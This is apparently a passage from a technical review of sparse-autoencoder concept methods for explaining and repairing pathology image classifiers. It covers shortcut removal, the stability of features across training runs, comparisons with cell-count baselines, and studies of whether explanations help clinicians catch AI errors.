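Kim and colleagues used PICASSO to repair a tumor classifier that relied on tissue folds. They had deliberately created this reliance by training the classifier on data in which folds tended to occur in normal tissue. They then tested it on data in which the folds occurred in tumors instead.

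To find the features that represent folds, they labeled 1,000 tiles with folds and 1,000 clean ones and trained a sparse logistic regression to separate them. They raised and lowered the features it selected and checked whether folds appeared or disappeared in the generated images. Five features passed this check. At test time, they set these five to zero, decoded the embeddings and ran the same classifier without retraining it.

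Averaged over ten random splits of the data, sensitivity (the share of tumor samples that the classifier detects) was 0.990 on validation data with the original bias and 0.612 on the reversed data. Turning off the small set of fold features raised it to 0.950 on the reversed data, which recovered most of the loss.

Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, though. Suppose a classifier has the logit 1 + 2 × tumor − 4 × fold, where each concept is 0 or 1. On the biased data, where only normal tissue has folds, it classifies every sample correctly, with a logit of 3 for tumors and −3 for normal tissue. On the reversed data, where only tumors have folds, tumors get −1 and are missed, while normal tissue gets 1 and is called a tumor. Setting the fold to zero raises the tumor logit to 3 but leaves normal tissue at 1, because it has no fold to remove. Sensitivity rises from 0 to 1, but the classifier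 still calls every normal sample a tumor. Kim and colleagues don't report specificity for this test in their main text, so the repaired classifier may still raise many false alarms.

They checked for folds by eye in 100 generated images, and switching off the two strongest fold features removed the fold from more than 80% of them. But an embedding can retain a trace of a fold that the image generator doesn't draw. Training a new fold detector on the cleaned embeddings, as Bhalla and colleagues did for glasses in photographs of faces, would show how much remains.

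The main limitation is that the researchers knew about the shortcut from the start, so they could label examples of it. Their dictionary also had features for it. In ordinary use, the shortcut may be unknown or the dictionary may have no features for it. In the pathology classifier from the blog post described earlier, for example, no feature correlated with the spurious variable. The experiment also didn't test whether PICASSO could *discover* the folds, because the researchers used the labels to choose which features to remove. A test of discovery would check whether a pathologist who hadn't heard about the folds could find them among the biased classifier's most important features.

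### Real differences in scanning and preparation

*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar repair on tissue that had really been scanned and prepared in different ways. The researchers predicted whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery, using small round tissue samples called spots. Their encoder, H0-mini, produces 768 numbers per tile, which a sparse autoencoder expands into 3,840 features.

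To find scanner features, Witte and colleagues used 8,141 spots scanned on both an Aperio and a 3DHistech machine. A linear classifier learned to identify the scanner from the features. Because both scans show the same tissue, the classifier couldn't use differences between patients. They ranked the features by how strongly they pointed to the 3DHistech scanner and set the top ones to zero, which they call masking. They then trained a relapse classifier on the remaining features, using only Aperio scans.

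The table gives its AUC in percent. The standard sections are 2.5 micrometers thick and stained with hematoxylin for 4 minutes. The first two rows use scanners the autoencoder saw in training, and the next four are the unseen domains.

| Test set | Original embeddings | All 3,840 features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio, standard sections | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
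| 3DHistech, same sections | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| Tissue from another part of the prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| Thin sections (1 micrometer) | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| Thick sections (10 micrometers) | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| Long staining (40 minutes in hematoxylin) | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| Mean of the four unseen domains | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

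Masking 3,500 features raised the mean on unseen domains from 61.42 to 62.16. Most of the gain came from one domain, tissue from another part of the prostate, which had the standard thickness, staining and scanner. The mean of the other three domains rose only from 60.11 to 60.31, so the method did very little against the changes in preparation it was supposed to handle.

On thin sections, the AUC fell from 60.48 to 58.63. The drop came from replacing the original embeddings with the autoencoder's features, which lowered the AUC to 57.78. Masking then raised it by 0.85 points. The autoencoder learned its dictionary from sections of standard thickness, so it may lack features for tissue that looks different when cut very thin. The relapse classifier receives only the features, so it can't use any information left in the residual.

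The repair had a much smaller effect than in the fold experiment because there was no comparable shortcut to remove. Kim and colleagues trained their classifier on data in which folds predicted the label, whereas Witte and colleagues used scans from a single machine, so the scanner couldn't correlate with relapse. With the original embeddings, the relapse classifier did slightly better on the new scanner (68.58) than on the one used in training (68.20), so there was no scanner-related loss to recover. The larger drops were on thin, thick and heavily stained sections, and comparing two scanners doesn't necessarily identify the features those changes affect.

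Hua and Zhou (2026) report a more drastic failure of this kind in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*. They trained a classifier to ignore differences in staining, and it reached an AUC of 90.6% on five simulated centers with different stains. On 150 patients from other institutions, their method and all the others they tested did no better than chance. They attribute this to image scale, which the training hadn't addressed.

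### What the largest mask leaves behind

The ranking runs from the features that point most strongly to the 3DHistech scanner down to those that point most strongly to the Aperio scanner. Masking 3,500 of the 3,840 features therefore leaves 340 that include all of the strongest Aperio features, rather than the 340 least affected by the scanner. All four unseen domains were also scanned on the Aperio machine, so the mask may help simply because it keeps features that suit that scanner.

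Prediction may also have improved because a classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. Masking 3,500 random features would test this. Witte and colleagues masked random features when they measured a variant of the robustness index, and the index changed little until they had removed about a thousand. They don't report the relapse AUC for random masks, so it isn't clear that the choice of features produced the gain in prediction.

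The best number of features to mask also differed between domains. On the two familiar scanners, masking 256 features gave the best or tied-best results. On thin sections, the best mask covered 2,048 features and gave an AUC of 58.83. The same mask lowered the AUC on thick sections from 58.40 to 57.76, while masking 3,500 raised it to 59.62. No single mask suits both kinds of section, because a feature can be misleading on one and still carry useful information about relapse on the other.

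A hospital would have trouble choosing its own mask because it would need patients with known outcomes, and a five-year relapse label can take five years to collect. Witte and colleagues tried 13 mask sizes and reported the gain for the 3,500-feature mask on the same unseen domains where it had the highest mean. Some of the 0.74-point gain may therefore be due to chance.

### Letting pathologists pick the artifacts

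In ProtoMIL, people decide which features to remove. Sun, van Midden and colleagues introduced the method in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025). They train a sparse autoencoder on CONCH embeddings and collect example tiles for each feature. Pathologists can inspect and name these concepts and mark those irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as ink or staining artifacts. The slide classifier then makes its predictions without the marked concepts.

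Unlike the fold test, this doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular artifact beforehand. A pathologist who reviews the concepts might find pen marks that nobody had thought to label. It also works without paired scans or a list of which hospital each slide came from.

But people can only remove the artifacts they recognize. Howard and colleagues found that image texture statistics still differed between hospitals after stain normalization, and few pathologists would notice this in example tiles. The tiles that activate a feature most strongly can also fail to show that it responds to more than one thing, as in the earlier example of plasma cells and blur, so removing an "ink" feature might also remove information about the disease.

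### When the hospital signal contains disease signal

De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove information about the medical center from an embedding without bias, because patients differ between centers and the directions for center and disease are probably not perpendicular. Howard and colleagues found that tumor stage varied by hospital in all six cancer types they tested. HPV status varied by hospital in head and neck cancer, the disease in which SCALE tried to edit slides from one HPV status to the other.

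A small example shows how a correction can go wrong. Suppose 70% of hospital A's tiles are high-grade tumor, compared with 30% of hospital B's. One direction in the embedding encodes grade, with a value of 1 for high and 0 for low. A perpendicular direction encodes the stain, with a value of 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B. The average embeddings of the two hospitals then differ by 0.4 along the grade direction and by 1 along the stain direction. A researcher who treats this difference as the "hospital direction" and removes it from every embedding also removes part of the grade direction. The share of its squared length that is lost is

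$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+1^2}\approx 0.14$$

If the stains differ by only 0.2, the share rises to 0.16/0.20, or 80%. The correction does the most damage when the laboratories already stain alike, because the hospitals then differ mostly in their patients.

Comparing only tiles of the same grade would avoid this, but it requires reliable grades from both hospitals. Scanning the same sections twice, as Witte and colleagues did, avoids it without any labels, but isolates only the scanner's effect. Hospitals also differ in how they fix, cut and stain tissue, and nobody can prepare the same section twice. Neighboring sections from one block of tissue are the closest substitute.

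Even a perfect comparison can select features that matter for the disease. Suppose a feature for dark nuclei averages 1.0 in low-grade and 2.0 in high-grade tumors on one scanner, and 1.5 and 2.5 on another. This feature helps identify the scanner, so a method like EXPOSE might mask it and lose the grade information too. Subtracting 0.5 from the feature's value in every scan from the second scanner would remove the scanner difference and keep the grade information. But each new scanner needs its own measured correction, whereas a mask applies to any slide.

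One result from Witte and colleagues may show this kind of loss. They also ranked features by how strongly they indicated *either* scanner. When they masked the top 3,500, leaving the 340 features least indicative of the scanner, the AUC for relapse on validation data from the Aperio machine fell from 71.45 to 68.81. It stayed at 71.44 when the 340 remaining features included the strongest Aperio features instead. Features that indicate the scanner thus seem to carry information about relapse as well. A simpler possible explanation is that rarely active features also get small weights in a scanner classifier, and a set full of them would predict relapse badly because they provide so little signal of any kind.

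Some groups change the encoder instead of deleting features from its output. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to an encoder on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten encoders and measures their robustness with PathoROB. Altering a tile's color during training leaves its diagnosis unchanged, so the encoder can learn to respond less to color without anyone identifying a hospital direction. But the training covers only the alterations researchers think to include, and strong alterations can erase real differences. If stain intensity helps separate two kinds of tumor, an encoder trained to ignore it will separate them less well.

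## Whether the concepts are stable and add to simple measurements

Masking a scanner feature or switching off a fold feature depends on the dictionary containing that feature as a single unit. But a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a second training run can divide the same embeddings into different features, in which case the list of concepts partly reflects chance. Software can also count the cells on a slide and measure how much of it is tumor, and a model built on those simple measurements may predict just as well as one built on the concepts.

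### How many features return in a second run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one autoencoder to a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

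Only 42% of the features were shared between runs, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the unmatched features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, yet the most similar feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A feature that pathologists rate as highly readable may therefore not reappear if the autoencoder is retrained.

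The overlap shrank with larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Autoencoders with an $L_1$ penalty were more stable than TopK ones. PICASSO and *Histoscope* both use TopK dictionaries with more than 40,000 features, and both TopK and large dictionaries were associated with low overlap in language models.

The problem also occurs with images. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several general vision models, four times each, changing only the seed. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the average similarity between features from different runs was about 0.5 after the best pairing. They read this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts returning and half being new, but it could equally mean that every feature returned in a badly altered form. Prov-GigaPath's tile encoder was also trained with the DINOv2 method, but photographs are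 much more varied than stained tissue, so the figure for a pathology encoder could be higher or lower. The best pathology evidence so far is the Gleason study, where the maps of five shapes hardly changed over seven alignments.

### Which features carry the prediction

A dictionary with many unstable features could still be useful if those features hardly mattered. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, features had matches in about 75% of the other runs. This rate was much higher than in the Pythia experiment, although the model and layer were different and the dictionary was half the size. Most features had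 matches either in nearly every run or in almost none.

They then zeroed some of the stable features, which return in at least 95% of runs, and four times as many unstable ones, which return in at most 5%. The larger number made up for the unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of word pieces, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones). Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more.

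If this holds for tissue, other runs would probably also find a feature whose removal changes many predictions. But the damage from removing a feature is averaged over ordinary text. In pathology, a sign that appears in one tumor in a hundred could be among the rare, unstable features and hardly change the average, yet still determine the diagnosis for those patients.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the embedding space. The runs seem to divide this region along different axes, which directly affects ablation.

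Suppose a tile has an activation of 3 for each of three features in dictionary A, whose directions are the ordinary axes of a three-dimensional space. Dictionary B has the directions

$$b_1=\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad b_2=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad b_3=\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These are also perpendicular and have length 1. No feature in A has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in B, so there would be no matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet B also reconstructs the tile exactly, again with three activations of 3. Suppose a classifier's logit depends only on the first axis, with a weight of 1.

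| Feature removed | Change in logit, dictionary A | Change in logit, dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | +1 |
| All three | −3 | −3 |

Every number in the table is a correct ablation result. A researcher using dictionary A would report that the classifier depends on a single concept, whereas with dictionary B, two concepts seem to count toward the label and one against it. Only the effect of removing the whole group of concepts is the same for both dictionaries.

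An ablation can therefore show that the classifier depends on a direction, but showing that it depends on *one particular concept* also requires evidence for that way of dividing the space. The most direct test would be to repeat the entire procedure with new seeds, including naming and ranking the features, perhaps starting with PICASSO's top five metastasis features. If each new dictionary yielded five similarly named features whose ablation flipped the predictions for the same tiles, the original result would be unlikely to be due to the seed. Repeating only the ablation with the same dictionary would not test this.

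### Splitting and merging

The choice of dictionary size has a similar effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for the language model Gemma 2. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

Some of the inserted features reduced the error, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something altogether. Others increased it because they duplicated features already in the smaller dictionary, so they had to replace those features instead of being added alongside them. In some cases, two specific features replaced a general one, which researchers call feature splitting.

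Features can also merge, because sparsity favors using one combined feature over several separate ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each color and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active. To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

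A large dictionary might combine gland shape and stain, with one feature for cribriform glands in darkly stained slides and another for cribriform glands in pale ones. A pathologist shown the tiles that most strongly activate the first feature would probably name it "cribriform glands". Ablating it would remove the stain signal along with the glands, so if the predicted grade dropped, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model had relied on the glands or used the stain as a shortcut. A smaller dictionary might have had separate features for the shape and the stain.

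Leask and colleagues conclude that no single number of features is correct for every purpose and suggest trying several. The number varies widely across the pathology studies. With the same UNI2-h encoder, the Gleason study used 2,048 features and SCALE used 12,288. The two studies also used different tissue, so their results don't show how much the number of features alone changed the concepts.

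### Features that miss their own concept

A feature can activate only on tiles that show plasma cells and still miss many other tiles that show them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses in text, using a Gemma 2 dictionary with a million features. They gave a language model 15 text excerpts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

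Most features responded to most of the new texts, but 82 (6%) of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores responded to half or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the texts themselves rarely caused these failures, people rated 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with other texts and without knowing which had failed. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, so the 6% may not apply to the whole dictionary.

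One known cause is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. A "lymphocyte" feature could similarly stay inactive on dense clusters of lymphocytes if another feature covers those clusters.

Ablating a feature with low sensitivity removes only part of its concept's effect on the prediction. Suppose ten tiles contain plasma cells and each adds 0.2 to a slide's logit. If the plasma cell feature is active on only six of them, zeroing it lowers the logit by 1.2 instead of 2.0, so the ablation understates how much the classifier depends on plasma cells.

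This result comes from text, but researchers can run the same test in pathology without a language model. Pathologists can mark every tile that shows a given pattern on new slides, and researchers can count how many of those tiles activate the feature. The comparisons with cell counts and gene maps already penalize missed tiles to some extent, because they include all tiles, not only those that activate the feature most strongly.

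### More stable dictionaries, and a different use for them

Several groups have changed the training to make the features more stable. Fel and colleagues require each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This keeps the directions close to the data. A relaxed version that allows small deviations reconstructs about as well as ordinary autoencoders and is much more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a standard one.

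Neither fix ensures that a classifier uses the concepts. A method can return the same directions on every run even if the classifier uses different ones, so a stable dictionary needs the same ablation tests as any other.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) addresses features that cover scattered parts of an image, such as a park bench feature that also responds to grass. The method groups neighboring parts of the image that the model treats as related. Penalties during training are designed to favor features that cover a whole group and to reduce the sharing of features between groups. In one layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text, the overlap between features and coherent regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match.

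That improves coherence, which is separate from whether a feature reappears in another run. The approach might suit glands, which form continuous regions, but it seems less suitable for mast cells and other isolated cells because the penalty favors features that fill a region.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that the disappointing results concern concepts researchers had specified in advance. In one evaluation of 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the language model's own activations. In another, prompting a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with a feature. Sparse autoencoders succeeded at tasks where the goal was to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

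By this argument, PICASSO's fold repair is a weak use of an autoencoder. Kim and colleagues could have used their labeled tiles to learn a fold direction in the original embeddings and removed it without an autoencoder. Comparing the two repairs would show whether the autoencoder helped. The search for signs of EGFR mutation is a better use, because hobnail cells appeared near the top of the list without anyone having to specify them in advance.

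An unstable dictionary can also be useful for discovery, as long as the test that follows doesn't depend on it. For example, once a feature has led researchers to hobnail cells, pathologists can grade those cells by eye on new slides. Instability is a bigger problem in a search for unknown shortcuts. If a scanner artifact has no feature in one run, it won't appear in the list, and researchers will have no reason to look further. Searching several dictionaries would reduce that risk.

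### Cell counts against foundation models

Even a stable concept may add little to what a laboratory can already measure. In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, Ndubuisi (2026) tested this by predicting the activity of four gene programs in 285 breast cancer patients from TCGA who had both slides and gene expression measurements. Each program is a set of genes that reflects estrogen-driven growth (ER/luminal), cell division (proliferation), the basal subtype or the immune response. A patient's score for a program is the average standardized expression of its genes.

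Ndubuisi encoded about 200 tiles per patient with each of 11 encoders, averaged the embeddings and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small. Five-fold cross-validation kept each patient entirely in either the training or the test set, and all preprocessing took place within the training folds. Ndubuisi evaluated the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores, which is 1 if the model puts the patients in the right order.

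Randomly reassigning the scores to patients showed that all 44 combinations of encoder and program performed better than chance. This test can't identify the signal, so Ndubuisi also fitted simpler models to 284 of the patients. One used the areas of tissue types such as carcinoma, connective tissue and necrosis. Another used technical properties such as scanner resolution and focus, and a third used 54 cell-count features. The embedding in the table is from UNI2, the best encoder for every program.

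| Gene program | Tissue areas | Technical properties | 54 cell counts | UNI2 embedding | Embedding plus tissue areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER/luminal | 0.207 | −0.056 | 0.438 | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Proliferation | 0.229 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Basal | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| Immune | 0.082 | −0.003 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.562 |

The embedding outperforms the cell counts by only 0.043 to 0.085. With 284 patients, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between two models on the same patients can usually be estimated more precisely, but Ndubuisi reports a significance test only for the comparison with tissue areas, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

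For the basal program, tissue areas alone predicted almost as well as the embedding (p = 0.77). Ndubuisi's conclusion that composition fully explains the basal signal is too strong, because a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two models use the same information, and technical properties also predicted this program to some extent. For the other three programs, the embedding was clearly better than tissue areas.

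### When the ranking reversed

An earlier version of the analysis used CONCH for three of the four programs because the benchmark then covered only nine encoders. In that version, the cell counts beat the embedding on the immune program, 0.518 to 0.470. Ndubuisi calls this an error and corrected it by switching to UNI2.

The six pathology encoders beat the cell counts in 16 of 24 comparisons, though the benchmark's figures for the encoders include one more patient than the cell-count results. On the immune program, only UNI2, Virchow and Phikon-v2 beat the counts. The benchmark's other five entries, general-purpose encoders and compressed versions of their embeddings, never beat them in any comparison. Ndubuisi chose UNI2 using the same patients, which slightly favors the embedding. A laboratory that already uses CONCH could well do better with cell counts for this task.

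Other parts of the design favor the counts. The counts come from whole slides, while the embeddings cover about 200 tiles and are simply averaged, which gives a small group of tumor cells very little weight. An attention model on all the tiles might widen the gap. The counts also aren't entirely simple measurements, since they come from OpenTME, a dataset that the company Aignostics produced with its own AI models. Their advantage is that a person can check them by drawing the detected cells on the slide.

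The study has no external test set with both slides and gene expression. Its cross-validation folds separate patients but not hospitals, so hospital signatures could improve the embeddings' results. In a related analysis, Ndubuisi found 14,610 significant correlations of cell and tissue measurements with the main axes of variation in the embeddings. Only 47% remained significant after adjustment for scanner resolution. If a feature is named only because it correlates with a cell count, that correlation needs the same adjustment.

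### What a simple baseline does to an ablation

If removing a feature lowers a model's predicted basal score, the model depends on that feature, even if a simpler baseline model predicts equally well. But the baseline's performance raises the question of whether the feature's name describes how the model uses it. For example, a feature that pathologists call "solid sheets of tumor cells" may serve the model as a measure of tumor area, because slides with more tumor also have more of these sheets.

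A researcher could separate the effect of tumor amount from that of growth pattern by predicting the feature's average activation on each slide from the tissue areas, then removing only the part that the areas don't predict. If the basal score hardly changed, "amount of tumor" would be the better description of the feature. If the score fell nearly as much as before, the growth pattern would affect it beyond the area the pattern covers. The same test with the 54 counts would be stricter.

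### Signal that no concept names

A dictionary can also leave out information that the classifier uses. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original, and Leask and colleagues found features in larger dictionaries that were entirely missing from smaller ones. With only a smaller dictionary, the information in those features remains in the residual, the difference between the original and its reconstruction.

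An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in an embedding and still lose the information that predicts the label. Suppose an embedding has a total variance of 100, and a single direction with a variance of 1 determines the label. An autoencoder that reconstructs everything except that direction explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information about the label. Training on squared error makes this more likely, because reconstructing large differences between tiles, such as fat versus tumor, reduces the loss far more than reconstructing subtle ones.

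The pathology results vary by task. PICASSO's reconstructions barely changed the average prediction, but SCOPE's classifier for microsatellite instability did much worse on new slides without the residual, which the named concepts don't capture. Even a complete list of those concepts' contributions would have missed part of the prediction.

Training a new classifier on the residual alone would show how much usable signal it contains. If the classifier performs well, the dictionary may lack a concept, or it may have captured a known concept only partly, as $L_1$ autoencoders tend to do. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can remove the directions of the named concepts from the residual and train the classifier again. With a large dictionary, this has to be done for a few relevant concepts at a time, because thousands of directions together span the whole embedding space and removing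 them all would leave nothing to test.

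## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

Ablations and repeated training runs can show whether an explanation describes the model correctly, but not how doctors will respond to it. A correct explanation makes diagnosis safer only if it leads doctors to reject wrong predictions they would otherwise have accepted.

### When correct explanations didn't help

The best-known experiment on this question used chest x-rays and ran in 2022 and early 2023, before the concept methods for pathology slides existed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three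 with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half also saw image explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
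| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This isn't clear evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule out that explanations undo more than half of the harm the model causes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, argues that explanations can be counterproductive, but it cites only the 9.1-point drop in accuracy with explanations. Accuracy fell further without them, so this experiment doesn't support that argument.

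The explanations revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice that the model was using bone density, work out that low bone density was a sign of age, and discount the prediction. A written concept such as "low bone density" would have made the first step easier, but the clinician would still have had to do the other two.

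### Liking an explanation, following it and catching errors

Many studies ask clinicians whether they like an explanation. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* asked five gastroenterologists to compare heatmaps, TCAV concept scores and displays of typical examples. Four wanted an explanation but disagreed about which kind, and the fifth preferred none. These preferences are useful to designers, but they don't show whether an explanation helps doctors correct a wrong diagnosis.

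Confidence is also a poor measure of safety. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists were shown the five most similar slides from an archive. All four became more confident in both grading liver cancer and detecting metastases, but one became less accurate at detecting metastases.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An explanation can help people accept correct advice without helping them reject incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.69 to 1.20).

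Suppose an AI with those rates advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 100. Without explanations, people would follow 629 pieces of correct advice and override 40 wrong ones, for 669 right answers. With explanations, they would follow 671 and override 38, for 709 right answers. Accuracy would rise by four percentage points even though people would catch two fewer errors.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change. The average gain could come entirely from following correct predictions more often, so it doesn't show that explanations helped dermatologists catch the model's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used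 only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who followed every prediction would have scored perfectly.

### Automation bias among pathologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate before some DNA tests, because a sample with too few tumor cells can give a false negative. The experts first worked alone. After a two-week break, they repeated the task with a cell-detection model's estimates available. The model made realistic errors, and its detections were highly accurate on only about half of the images.

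AI help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. But it sometimes misled them about whether a sample exceeds the 25% needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been right without AI followed it to the wrong side of that threshold. In 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side, so these switches added nine wrong decisions overall.

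Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 harmful switches out of 560 estimates. But the 560 include estimates where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If, for example, the AI had been wrong in 100 estimates that the experts had got right alone, 38 switches would be a rate of 38%. Some of the switches may also be ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't measure because it had no group that repeated the task without AI.

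*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more fully how strongly the AI's estimate influenced the final answer. In a regression, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident during the AI-aided round relied on it more.

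The screen showed example images and the detected cells with every AI estimate. The experiment therefore shows that pathologists can make mistakes even when they see an explanation, but not whether the explanation made mistakes more or less likely.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI, in random order. An uncaught error in this task could be fatal. Sensitivity for invasive carcinoma rose from 0.827 without AI to 0.888 with it (p = 0.029). Over the 312 readings of carcinoma slides, the pathologists would miss about 54 carcinomas without AI and 35 with it.

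The model missed six carcinomas. Across 48 AI-assisted readings of these cases, the eight pathologists caught the carcinoma 29 times and missed it 19 times. The tool prevented more misses than it caused, but in five of those 19 readings, the pathologist had recognized the carcinoma without AI.

All six wrong predictions had a low confidence score, and the pathologists could also switch on a heatmap. Some less experienced pathologists still gave up a correct diagnosis to follow the model, in some cases accepting its result of low-grade or no dysplasia (precancerous change). As in the tumor cell experiment, no group saw the prediction without the extra information, so the effect of the heatmap is unknown.

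### Are concepts better than heatmaps?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or examples were associated with improvements in both objective results and clinicians' opinions. Heatmaps and similar attributions more often improved only the opinions. This is the best available reason to expect concepts to help more than heatmaps, but Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

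The chest x-ray experiment also provides only weak support for image explanations. With the standard model, predictions alone led to an improvement of 2.9 points, compared with 4.4 points when explanations were added. With the biased model, explanations had no significant effect.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with typical examples. The feature explanations also made them more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

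*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* reports a small study that is the closest in pathology to a test of named concepts. Three pathologists reviewed 20 slides, four of which the model had misclassified. For each slide, they saw the prediction, the 20 tiles the model had selected and a list of possible concepts. At least two of the three expressed doubt about each wrong prediction. For one false positive, they pointed out that the tiles showed normal connective tissue, which couldn't support a diagnosis of tumor.

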